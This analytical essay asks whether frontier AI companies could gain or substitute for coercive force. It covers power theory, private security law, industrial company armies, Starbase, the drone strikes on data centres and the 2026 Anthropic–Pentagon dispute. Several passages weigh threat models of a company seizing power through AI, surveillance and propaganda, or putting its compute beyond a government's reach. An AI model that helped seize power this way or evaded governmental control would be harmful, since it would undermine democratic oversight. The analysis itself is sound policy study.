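# Coercive force and frontier AI companies: what they lack, what might replace it, and whether they could acquire it

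## What is coercive force, and why does its absence matter?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. They have money, huge data centres and hundreds of millions of users, but unlike governments, they have no armies, police or prisons. This raises the question of how far this lack of coercive force would limit a company's leaders if they wanted to act against a government's will. Political theorists have long asked versions of this question about feudal lords, generals and the very rich.

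In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. In it he ranked the actors he most feared might use powerful AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. He wrote that companies control data centres and frontier models and know best how to use them, but the main thing they lack is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". Much of the work of building an AI autocracy would therefore, in his view, be illegal for a company or at least look very suspicious. Amodei has an interest in how people see AI companies, though he used the passage to ask for more scrutiny of them.

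An organisation can have legitimacy without the infrastructure to use force, or the infrastructure without legitimacy. A government in exile may be recognised by many countries but have no police. A drug cartel has gunmen, safe houses and a payroll, but hardly anyone thinks it has a right to use them. A frontier AI company lacks both legitimacy and infrastructure, and acquiring one would not give it the other.

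### Force among the kinds of power

Coercive force is the ability to make people comply, or to stop them acting, by physical violence, arrest or confinement, or by a credible threat of these. The threat is usually enough. People pay an unarmed tax inspector partly because they know the police will come if they refuse for long enough. A company that dismisses a worker, closes an account or floods a country with propaganda may do great harm and may well get its way, but it is not using coercive force in this sense.

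In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defined power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do, and traced it to four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from people's need for meaning and shared norms, and economic power comes from control over producing and distributing goods. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* summarises Mann's definitions of the other two. Military power is organised physical violence, the power of "direct and immediate coercion". Political power is the regulation of a territory by making rules and settling disputes.

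An AI company has economic power. It also has some ideological power, because many people now get information and advice from its models. Amodei's worry that a company might "brainwash" its users is about this kind of power. The company has no military power and no political power of its own, though it can influence the people who hold political power.

Technical power, which these companies have most of, is harder to classify. Mann decided against counting science as a separate source of power, although another sociologist, Ralph Schroeder, had argued that it is an autonomous structure of modern society alongside the market and the state. Mann argued that scientists build great techniques of power, but "usually in the service of others". His example was nuclear power, which was taken over by those who already held economic, political and military power. If Mann is right, a frontier AI company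 resembles a weapons laboratory, which is indispensable for a while and then becomes subordinate. The comparison is imperfect because the physicists handed over a finished device, whereas an AI company generally keeps running its models after selling access to them and has a large business of its own to support it.

Mann also distinguishes orders that subordinates consciously obey from power that spreads without anyone giving an order, as when a market shifts and people have to adapt. Armies and governments rely most on orders, while an AI company's power over outsiders is mostly diffuse. Its leaders can give orders to employees but not to police officers, no matter how much software they have sold to the police department. They lack command, which here means the power to give armed people or machines orders that they will follow, as distinct from supplying, funding or advising them.

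Mann treats military power as separate from political power. Schroeder noted in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on Mann's work, that this is the most distinctive part of Mann's scheme and a contentious one, since most theorists treat armies as part of the state. Domhoff gives Mann's reasons for separating the two. The earliest states had little or no military capability, and most states in history have not controlled all the armed forces on the territory they claimed. Some armies have conquered territory without being controlled by the states where they were based. Even armies under official state control usually stand apart from other institutions, which is why generals can overthrow governments. The dispute matters for AI companies because, if force belonged to states by definition, a company could get it only by becoming a state or capturing one. On Mann's view, another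 kind of organisation might hold it, and Domhoff adds that any of the four kinds of power can turn into any other. Mann (2012), in *Globalizations*, also cautioned that the four are ideal types that never occur in pure form. A company's lack of force today therefore doesn't settle whether it could convert its wealth into force.

### What "legitimate" adds

The standard definition of the state rests on force. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) argued that a state must be defined by its distinctive means, physical force, because the goals of states vary too much. He defined a state as a community that, inside a given territory, "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Other people and institutions may use violence only as far as the state permits.

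The word "successfully" in Weber's definition means that a state must actually hold the monopoly, and it can lose part of it. LASA Forum's *The Patrimonialization of State Coercion* describes alliances between armed groups and regional political families on Colombia's Caribbean coast, where control over violence had partly passed into private hands. Weber calls violence "legitimate" if people consider it legitimate, whether or not they are right to. They may do so out of tradition, out of devotion to an exceptional leader, or because they accept the legality of the rules under which an official acts. Modern officials depend mainly on legality.

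Belief of this kind reduces the amount of force a state needs. When officers arrest someone under a warrant, the neighbours do not intervene, the bank freezes the account on request, and the jailer opens the cell without needing persuasion. Most of these people never see a weapon. If a company's men dragged a regulator out of her office, bystanders would call the police, and the people whose cooperation the company needed next would refuse or resist. The company would need far more force than the state at each step to get the same result.

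Coercive force also requires much more than weapons. Weber wrote that organised rule needs a staff that obeys and the material goods that violence requires. Staff obey partly because they accept the ruler's claim to rule, and partly because they fear losing their pay and honour. Mann, as Schroeder explains, distinguished despotic power over a society from infrastructural power, which works through it. Today's democracies have little despotic power but a great deal of infrastructural power, since they can register, tax, judge and police people across a whole country. Mann's term fits what Amodei called "infrastructure", though Amodei probably did not have it in mind. A company with a few thousand engineers and a data centre does not have a state's nationwide network of courts, prisons and police stations.

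### What force does for someone seeking power

A person who wants power against a government's will needs force, or a substitute for it, for three purposes. The first is to compel others, such as making an official sign, a rival withdraw or a crowd disperse. The second is to protect themselves from arrest and their property from seizure. The third is to hold on to what they have taken while others keep trying to get it back.

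These jobs have different requirements. A single threat may compel if it is frightening enough. Protection has to work at the specific place and time it is needed. Holding never ends and takes the most people, because rule, in Weber's account, requires continuous administration. Someone who could black out a city might extract a concession from its mayor, but would be no closer to running the city.

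A substitute for force is an asset that achieves something force achieves, but without violence. Amodei's essay gives a reason to think substitutes could achieve a lot. Discussing what a vast population of AI systems might do, he doubts that control requires physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He also thinks it possible that a country could be taken over through surveillance and propaganda alone, without anyone ever seeing clearly what was happening.

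This is the main challenge to the idea that force matters, and it has some merit. A remote employer directs people it never meets. But those people work for pay, and if either side cheats the other, the dispute goes to a court whose judgments the state enforces. The arrangement therefore still depends on force, which the state supplies. Amodei's possibility would require people to keep obeying after the state had told them to stop, and he described no case of that. He did point to a change that could matter more for holding power. Autocracies have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI might remove that limit for whoever commands the machines.

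### Wealth without weapons

A modern company's position has a close parallel in the political history of the rich. Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, built a theory of oligarchy around the question of who holds the means of coercion, and acknowledged Weber's influence on it. He defines oligarchs as people whose power rests on concentrated wealth, which they all want to defend. *Ruling Oligarchies* (2011), a chapter of his book *Oligarchy*, sets out the ways they have done so: they can be fully armed, hire coercion and partly disarm, or disarm completely in exchange for reliable guarantees from a higher authority.

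For most of history the rich kept castles and militias. In a modern state under the rule of law, which *Civil Oligarchies* (Winters, 2011) calls a civil oligarchy, they are fully disarmed and only the state uses coercion to defend their fortunes. Property has therefore changed from a claim that the owner enforced himself, like a feudal lord's claim to his land, into a right that the state enforces. The state protects a billionaire's shares against thieves, other billionaires and, if the courts work, its own officials.

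Nearly everything an AI company owns depends on the state to enforce its ownership. Its shares, patents, contracts and leases exist because courts will uphold them, and so does the company itself as a legal person. Even its chips, which are physical objects, stay in its possession mainly because the police would respond if someone stole them. A company that broke with its government would therefore be in conflict with the institution that protects its assets.

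Even after being disarmed, the rich have still got a government to back down by making its taxes expensive to enforce. Winters's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011) describes what happened after the top rate of US federal income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Rich Americans lobbied for lower rates, and many legally avoided the tax or evaded it. In 1921, the worst year, their tax filings fell to an average of 19 percent of the 1916 level, and people with incomes above $1 million filed at a tenth of the earlier rate. The merely well-off, who had less money for lawyers and less nerve, filed more often than before. Congress cut taxes on the richest in 1921, 1924 and 1926, and they began to file again. Winters calls this a tax strike, but his account mixes legal avoidance with evasion, so the figures may overstate the amount of open defiance.

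Wealthy people without coercive force have also helped to bring down an armed ruler. Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for decades, controlled the means of coercion and protected the fortunes of the wealthy. When his grown children's looting endangered that protection, the wealthy deserted him and he fell, according to *Winters on Oligarchy* (2011), a law blog's summary of the theory. This is much weaker evidence that the wealthy could have governed in his place than that they helped to remove him.

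Winters expects the bargain to last only while both sides keep it. He wrote in The American Interest that wealthy people re-arm or hire militias again whenever modern states fail to protect property. An AI company that feared expropriation would have the same motive, but a motive alone would not give it an army. A reviewer of the book in La Vie des idées complained that his discussion of classical Athens infers how the rich defended their wealth without showing it. This weakness affects his ancient cases more than his account of the modern state, where few would dispute that the rich have given up private armies.

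Winters's account of oligarchs fits AI companies loosely in one respect. His oligarchs mostly want the government to leave their money alone, whereas the worry about AI companies is that their leaders might want to direct the government or replace it. That calls for compelling and holding as well as protection, and a tax strike would not achieve it. Winters also told an interviewer in FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025) that oligarchs are strongest in ordinary times and most vulnerable in deep crises, when leaders consider measures they would otherwise find unimaginable. A company that openly defied its government would create such a crisis.

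### A warrant for the chief executive

Suppose a judge signs a warrant to arrest a frontier AI company's chief executive, and four officers arrive at headquarters to carry it out. What could the company do?

If police came to make an arrest at a frontier AI company, its security guards could lock the doors. That might delay the officers for an hour, but it would give the state grounds to arrest the guards, and more officers would come. To stop the arrest by force, the company would need armed people under its command who were ready to fight the police and whoever came after them, and no frontier AI company has such people.

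The company's lawyers could do better. They might persuade a judge to quash the warrant, or a friendly minister or prosecutor might have the case dropped, and the officers would go home. Prospect's *Democracy's terrible secret*, a review of Winters's later book *The Blind Spot*, recounts a similar case in the United States. Donald Alexander, a tax lawyer whom President Nixon put in charge of the Internal Revenue Service in 1973, quashed all but one of 483 criminal tax cases against very rich Americans that were being prepared for trial. The protection was complete, or nearly so, and nobody used force, but it depended on an official with the power to stop the cases choosing to do so. The company's lawyers and political friends would likewise rely on a decision that belongs to the state, and a different official could reverse it.

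The executive could pay to fly abroad before the warrant was signed. This would avoid arrest for as long as another state was willing to give shelter, but the data centres would stay behind.

The company's remaining assets might make a government regret the warrant or hesitate to seek another, but they would not stop four police officers from bringing the executive in. The company could threaten to withdraw a service that hospitals or the army depend on. It could appeal to its users, some of whom might fill the street outside, though it could not order them to stay. It could use its models to draft legal filings and plan publicity, and if its leaders were willing to commit further crimes, they might try to disrupt the police's computers.

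The arrest alone would not give the state control of the company, because its staff could keep working under a deputy. The officers would then have to return to arrest the deputy or seize the servers.

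## What armed force may a company hold today?

Frontier AI companies employ guards at their offices and data centres, and bodyguards for their leaders. They rarely publish how many, so the best public figures are for spending to protect their chief executives. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* puts Meta's spending on Mark Zuckerberg and his family at $22 million in 2025, more than Google, Apple, Amazon and Netflix combined. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, spent $3.5 million, up from $690,000 two years earlier. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500, 39.7 percent gave their top executives a security benefit in 2025, and the median package was worth about $136,000.

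Company accounts don't show all security spending. Fortune (2025) noted that Tesla disclosed only $500,000 for guarding Elon Musk in 2024, but that Musk has his own security companies. Meta (2026) gave more detail in its annual statement to shareholders, writing that it pays for guards at Zuckerberg's homes and on his personal travel, and gives him a further $14 million a year before tax for his family's security. These sums are still small by the standards of armed forces. Meta's whole $22 million would pay for 220 bodyguards at $100,000 each.

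The bodyguards protect against attackers like the man who allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old, whom they also suspected of threatening to burn down a building at the company's headquarters. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI was then advertising four corporate security jobs, including one for a security leader at its data centres.

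Companies probably spend more of the money on data centres. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* quotes a security supplier's estimate of $5 million to $20 million for fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, even at smaller sites. A consultant told Forbes that advanced security can cost up to 5 percent of construction. At the rate Forbes gives, the land, power and building for a one-gigawatt site cost about $12 billion, so 5 percent would be $600 million. Much of that would pay for walls, cameras and sensors rather than armed guards.

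The United States has more than a million private security guards, roughly 800,000 police officers and detectives, and about 1.3 million people on active military duty. The largest guard company, Allied Universal, has around 800,000 employees worldwide. But most guards are unarmed, work alone or in small groups, and are trained to watch a door and call the police. Guards who refuse an order lose a job that is usually easy to replace, rather than risking prison as soldiers do. If a company told its guards to fight the police, most of them would probably leave.

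### What a guard may do

In most of the United States, private guards have almost no legal powers beyond those of other citizens. They can order trespassers to leave because the property owner has given them that authority. They can use reasonable force to defend themselves and others. They can make a citizen's arrest, but must promptly hand the person over to the police. A state licence usually lets them carry a gun at work if they have had the required training, but it does not let them search a house, serve a warrant or hold someone for questioning.

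Guards also carry more legal risk than police officers. An officer who arrests the wrong person on reasonable grounds has normally acted lawfully. In many states a guard who does the same may have committed false imprisonment, because a citizen's arrest for a serious crime is lawful only if someone actually committed the crime. Companies therefore tend to tell their guards to observe and report.

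### The legal limits on private force

No federal law caps the number of guards a company may hire, and in many states the company could arm them with semi-automatic rifles. But several laws stop a large guard force from becoming an army.

The oldest legal limits are state bans on private military units. In December 1879 Herman Presser led about 400 men with rifles through Chicago. They belonged to a society of German-American workers who had armed themselves partly against the police and employers' guards. Illinois had just banned groups other than the official militia and federal troops from drilling or parading with arms without the governor's licence, and a court fined Presser $10. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886). In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the court recognised an individual right to own guns but noted that the right does not prevent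 states from banning private paramilitary organisations.

Every US state now has a statute or constitutional clause against unauthorised military activity, though the wording varies and prosecutions are rare. Victims have sometimes enforced these laws by suing. In 1982 Vietnamese fishermen in Texas, whom the Ku Klux Klan had been threatening, persuaded a federal judge to order the Klan's armed wing to stop its military training. A company can employ ordinary guards without breaking these laws, but in many states it would break them by organising the guards into platoons and drilling them for combat, even if no one fired a shot.

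Machine guns are mostly unavailable to companies. A 1986 federal law bars private citizens and companies from possessing any machine gun that was not lawfully registered by May of that year, with narrow exceptions for firms that supply the government. The guns that qualify are few and expensive. Grenades and missiles also require federal registration, and regulators are unlikely to approve them for guarding company offices.

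Armed drones might reduce a company's need for willing gunmen, but in 2018 Congress made it illegal to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft. The fine of up to $25,000 per violation is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but anyone who used such a drone to hurt people would face much heavier charges.

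Companies in the United States may not even shoot down drones that threaten them. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime, and jamming its radio signals breaks communications law. Forbes reports that only certain government agencies may jam or intercept drones in the United States, while the rules in the Middle East give private companies more freedom. The owner of an American data centre can buy radar that detects an approaching drone, but then has to call the government.

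The law is much the same in computing, where AI companies are strongest. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, and it has no exception for victims. A company that traces an attack to a server may block the server and give the evidence to the FBI, but it may not "hack back" by breaking in to delete stolen files or disable the attacker's machine. The act exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Some politicians have proposed letting the government license private companies to do more.

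Someone planning to seize power would be willing to break all of these laws, so the laws are useful mainly because they make the preparations illegal. If recruiting and drilling a private army were lawful, the police would have to wait until it attacked someone. Because it is illegal, they could arrest the organisers while the army was still weak, if they noticed it and a prosecutor was willing to bring the case. A few thousand armed recruits would be hard to hide, but the purpose of lawful guards is hard to judge, because 500 men with rifles at a remote data centre might be protecting it or might be the start of a private army.

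Britain has stricter rules. Guards need a licence from the Security Industry Authority, a public body, and do not normally carry guns. The Public Order Act 1936, which Parliament passed when Oswald Mosley's fascists were marching in uniform, makes it a crime to organise or train people to take over the functions of the police or the armed forces. Britain and the United States differ even more in how they guard private nuclear sites. American nuclear power companies employ armed guards directly or through contractors, and since 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had the power to let those guards carry machine guns. In Britain the state supplies an armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary. The companies pay for it, but its officers answer to a chief constable rather than to the companies.

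If governments decide that frontier data centres need comparable protection, they could copy either model. Under the American one, a company's employees would have heavier weapons, but only for as long as the regulator allowed it.

### How industrial companies gained and lost private armies

American companies once held real force. In the late nineteenth century, employers facing a strike could hire armed men from the Pinkerton National Detective Agency. In July 1892 Henry Clay Frick, who ran Carnegie Steel, locked union workers out of the mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, and brought in about 300 Pinkerton men with rifles. They came up the river at night on two barges. Strikers and townspeople met them at the landing and fought them for most of a day, and at least ten people died. The Pinkertons surrendered, and a crowd beat them as they came ashore.

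The company won anyway, because the governor of Pennsylvania sent about 8,000 state militia, who occupied the town and let the mill reopen with replacement workers. The strike collapsed in November. One of the largest steel companies in the world, with the best-known private force in the country, had lost to its own workers before the state intervened on its side.

Congress responded with the Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893, which is still in force. The act bars the federal government from employing anyone from the Pinkerton agency or "similar" organisations, but it did not stop companies from hiring Pinkertons. In 1977 a federal appeals court read "similar" to cover only organisations that offer quasi-military forces for hire, so federal agencies can use ordinary guard companies. Some states went further than Congress and banned employers from importing armed guards.

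Pennsylvania's coal and steel companies had a more durable arrangement. Under laws of 1865 and 1866, the governor could commission men chosen by railways, mines and ironworks. These Coal and Iron Police had the powers of public officers but drew company wages. They evicted strikers' families from company houses and broke up pickets. In 1905 the state created its own police force, partly because of complaints about the private one, but the companies kept theirs. In 1929 Coal and Iron policemen beat a miner named John Barcoski to death, and the public outcry helped to discredit the system. Governor Gifford Pinchot revoked the commissions in 1931, which left the companies with armed guards who had no power of arrest.

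Ford did not need police commissions to run its own force, the Service Department. Under a former boxer named Harry Bennett, the department spied on workers, beat union organisers and by common estimate had about 3,000 men in the late 1930s. In March 1932 Ford guards and police from Dearborn, the Michigan town where the company had its main plant, fired on a march of unemployed workers, killing four and fatally wounding a fifth. The local police's support for the company largely explains why the department lasted. In May 1937 Bennett's men beat the union leader Walter Reuther and several others on an overpass outside the plant, in front of newspaper photographers whose pictures did the company great damage. Ford recognised the union in 1941, and Henry Ford II dismissed Bennett in 1945 and broke up his department.

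Starting in 1936, a US Senate committee led by Robert La Follette Jr. used subpoenas to investigate how common such forces were. It found that companies had hired spies and professional strikebreakers, and that steelmakers had stockpiled rifles, machine guns and tear gas. Republic Steel had bought more tear gas than any police force in the country. The Senate passed La Follette's bill against these practices in 1940, but the House of Representatives never acted on it.

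Several changes, rather than a single ban, disarmed the companies. Governors withdrew the companies' police powers, the Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal right to organise, and publicity made private violence riskier for employers. Employers also needed private force less once public police and courts reliably protected their property, much as in the bargain Winters describes.

Companies might be able to hold force again, since their earlier forces lasted for decades in a democracy, mostly with officials' consent. But their work was local and narrow. They controlled mill gates and company towns, and they targeted workers whom many officials also wanted to defeat. None of these companies used its men against the government, and Homestead suggests that any that tried would have failed.

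### Private employees with police powers

Some states still give public powers to private employees. Railways are the oldest case. A state can commission a railway's officers as police, and federal law then lets them enforce the law in other states where the railway has property. Under North Carolina's Company Police Act, the state's attorney general commissions officers who work for private agencies. They can make arrests as city officers can, but only on property that belongs to their employer or its clients, or while chasing someone who has just left it. A data centre's owner there could hire such an agency to put officers with full powers of arrest on its site. South Carolina gives every licensed guard a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they guard. In Virginia, judges can appoint private guards as "special conservators of the peace" and set out their powers in the order.

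These officers come closest to what Pennsylvania's companies had, but their powers end at or near the property line, and the state can revoke their commissions. If a judge issued a warrant for a chief executive in North Carolina, company police would have no more right to resist it than any other employee.

A company can also hire public police. In San Francisco, a city scheme known as 10(b) lets private employers pay for off-duty officers. Salesforce, a business software company, spent about $1 million on them between January 2024 and September 2025 for events such as its annual conference, according to invoices that Mission Local (2025) obtained. It had also paid for 30,911 hours of their work between 2018 and 2023, and Walgreens, a drugstore chain, paid for even more. Police sources told the outlet that officers around the conference would have to leave if the city needed them elsewhere.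 Salesforce has also paid for police technology through a foundation whose top donors are tech companies and billionaires, as Mission Local (2026) reported. Such gifts may well earn goodwill among police leaders, but they do not give the company command of the officers.

### Starbase

The town of Starbase, on the Gulf coast of Texas, is the hardest case to classify. It grew up around the launch site of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which also develops frontier AI. In 2025 its voters, nearly all of them SpaceX employees or their relatives, chose to make it a city. Its first mayor, Bobby Peden, was a SpaceX vice-president. One of the new government's first acts was to request a $1.55 million loan from SpaceX to keep it running until taxes came in (Texas Tribune, *Starbase, Texas' newest city, has liftoff*, 2025).

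Starbase at first hired off-duty deputies from the county sheriff, who could not be there around the clock. KRGV's *Cameron County sheriff's deputies to patrol city of Starbase* (2025) describes a plan to assign eight full-time deputies instead. That contract, which Gizmodo valued at $3.5 million, fell through, and in 2026 the city set up its own police department, hiring Glenn Bennett as chief in June. By early September it was recruiting six officers and two sergeants, who will patrol in Tesla Cybertrucks, according to Police1's *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department* (2026). Patrols had not yet begun and depended on equipment, staffing and the approval of the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement, which licenses the state's police. Koithan's *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government* (2026) reports that later that month the city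 was also looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor.

SpaceX has no formal place in the police chain of command. According to the job notice for the chief, City of Starbase's *Public Safety Director / Future Chief of Police*, he reports to the elected City Commission, and a city administrator oversees him day to day. The notice also lists protecting the spaceport and its "high-value assets" among the department's tasks, and describes the population as "SpaceX-centric". The commissioners answer to voters who mostly depend on SpaceX for their living, so the company would hardly need to give an order if it wanted the police to be strict with trespassers or lenient with its own managers.

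This is more than Salesforce gets for its money. Unlike the Coal and Iron Police, the officers work for a city, and Texas law governs their training, licences and conduct. Their legal status matters much more in a conflict with the government than in everyday policing, where critics of company towns have a point that it counts for little when one employer dominates the electorate. The county sheriff, the state police and federal agents can all make arrests in Starbase, and a local officer who blocked them would be committing a crime. There would be about eight local officers, and the state can withdraw their licences.

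The precedent might still matter if other companies followed it. A developer building a huge data centre on empty land could house its workers there, have them vote to form a city, and gain a friendly police force and a court. These would help it deal with protesters, local inspectors and perhaps union organisers. It would take a very large number of such towns to threaten a state government, let alone the federal government.

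### Who defends a data centre?

In theory, a data centre has three layers of defence. The company's fences and guards keep out intruders, the local police come when the guards call, and the armed forces deal with threats the police can't handle. Until 2026, no enemy had tested the third layer for a big American technology company.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Within days Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that firefighting added water damage (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). All three sites went offline, which disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was targeted deliberately because of its possible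 role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any of that work. Later drone strikes damaged Amazon's services in Bahrain again (Hancock 2026, *From missiles to malware*).

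Amazon's guards could do nothing about any of this, and its fences, cameras and alarms were there to stop people on foot or in vehicles. An attacker also doesn't have to hit the computers, because the cooling units and generators usually stand in the open, and a site without cooling has to shut down. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that the head of Constellation, an American power company, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Insurance policies generally exclude war. Forbes cites an estimate that Amazon gave up about $150 million by refunding its customers' March bills.

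Amazon's one defence of its own was to shift work to data centres in other regions and tell customers to do the same. It designs its services so that losing a single site should matter little, although losing several in the same area can leave too little capacity. Dispersal like this protects a business against missiles better than guards can. It would also make it harder for a government to shut the business down, at least if some of the sites were abroad.

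States did the fighting in the Iran war. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that by 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 hit something, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 did. Soliman takes these interception rates of 93 and 95 percent as evidence that defending data centres is feasible. That seems optimistic for any one site, since the rates cover whole countries and three drones took three data centres offline. To defend itself against a state attacking with thousands of missiles and drones, a company would need radar networks, interceptors and trained crews, which no AI company has.

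Some people now want air defences at data centres. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, suggested that doubling down on the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". Soliman says the Gulf states could put dedicated defences around clusters of data centres or cover them with the national systems that already protect cities and bases. A company might pay for a dedicated system through construction costs or fees, but in Soliman's account governments would carry out either option, with American help.

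American nuclear plants share responsibility for their defence with the government. Their operators must be able to fight off a small, well-armed group of saboteurs, but federal rules do not require them to prepare for an attack by an enemy of the United States, because that is the government's job. Data centres in the United States have no comparable rules, and experts told Axios that they could be vulnerable to physical strikes. Their owners may not jam or shoot down a hostile drone, so they would depend on the government from the start of a drone attack.

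## What can a state do to an AI company that refuses it?

A government that defends a company's data centres can also ban its products, force it to fill orders, seize its property or arrest its managers. In 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened to make the company work for it, because Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude without limits. The government never sent police, so the dispute is useful evidence of how much a state can do to a company without them, and of what might stop the state.

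### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Judge Rita Lin recounts this largely undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

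In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule. The department held that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that a supplier should not add further limits. Amodei said he wanted no say over particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

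Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the military.

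Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders, and wilful disobedience can be punished with up to a year in jail. The act plainly covers a steelmaker that would rather sell to someone else. It is much less clear whether it could make a company sell on terms it has never offered, or retrain a model to do what its makers had trained it to refuse. No court had to decide, because the government never carried out the threat. Lin later noted that the threat fitted badly with the designation, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

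Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He allowed six months for agencies that relied on them and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the handover. That warning was the closest the government came in public to threatening anyone with arrest. About an hour after Trump's statement, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

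Read literally, Hegseth's order covered Amazon and Google, which sell computing to the military and also supply the data centres that Anthropic runs on. Each supplier would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic could hardly have operated without them. The order could therefore have all but shut the company down without physical force. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called it attempted corporate murder.

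Agencies began to comply the same day. The office that manages the federal workforce blocked Claude, and the nuclear weapons agency soon told its teams to pause work that used it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stood. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Yet the next day, the official who had written the memo justifying it emailed Amodei about contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

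The government and Anthropic never reached a deal, and the company kept both limits. The government had damaged Anthropic but had not achieved compellence, which means using threats or harm to make an opponent do something. The department got what it wanted from OpenAI, which agreed to put its models on classified systems. However, Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* described Claude as so embedded in military work that replacing it would take time. The measures may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

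### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because the act allows no other court to review such decisions. The case under the other law, an older one on military purchasing, went to Lin's court in San Francisco.

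The two laws define the danger differently. The older one covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The 2018 act, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), covers "any person" who may sabotage an information system or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. An American supplier that openly restricts its product is hard to describe as an adversary, but easier to describe as a person who manipulates how the product works.

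Lin ruled first, on 27 August, and found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it. Much of her evidence came from the government's own papers. The department had written in its memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also stopped relying on its earlier claim that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

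The government's conduct after the designation also hurt its case. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Lin could not reconcile this with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, the judges reached this conclusion by reading "manipulate" as skilfully control and "deny" as decline to allow. Under those definitions, a supplier's actions can make it a risk whatever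 its reasons.

The two judges then found enough evidence that Claude might fail the military. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. On free speech, the D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its opinions.

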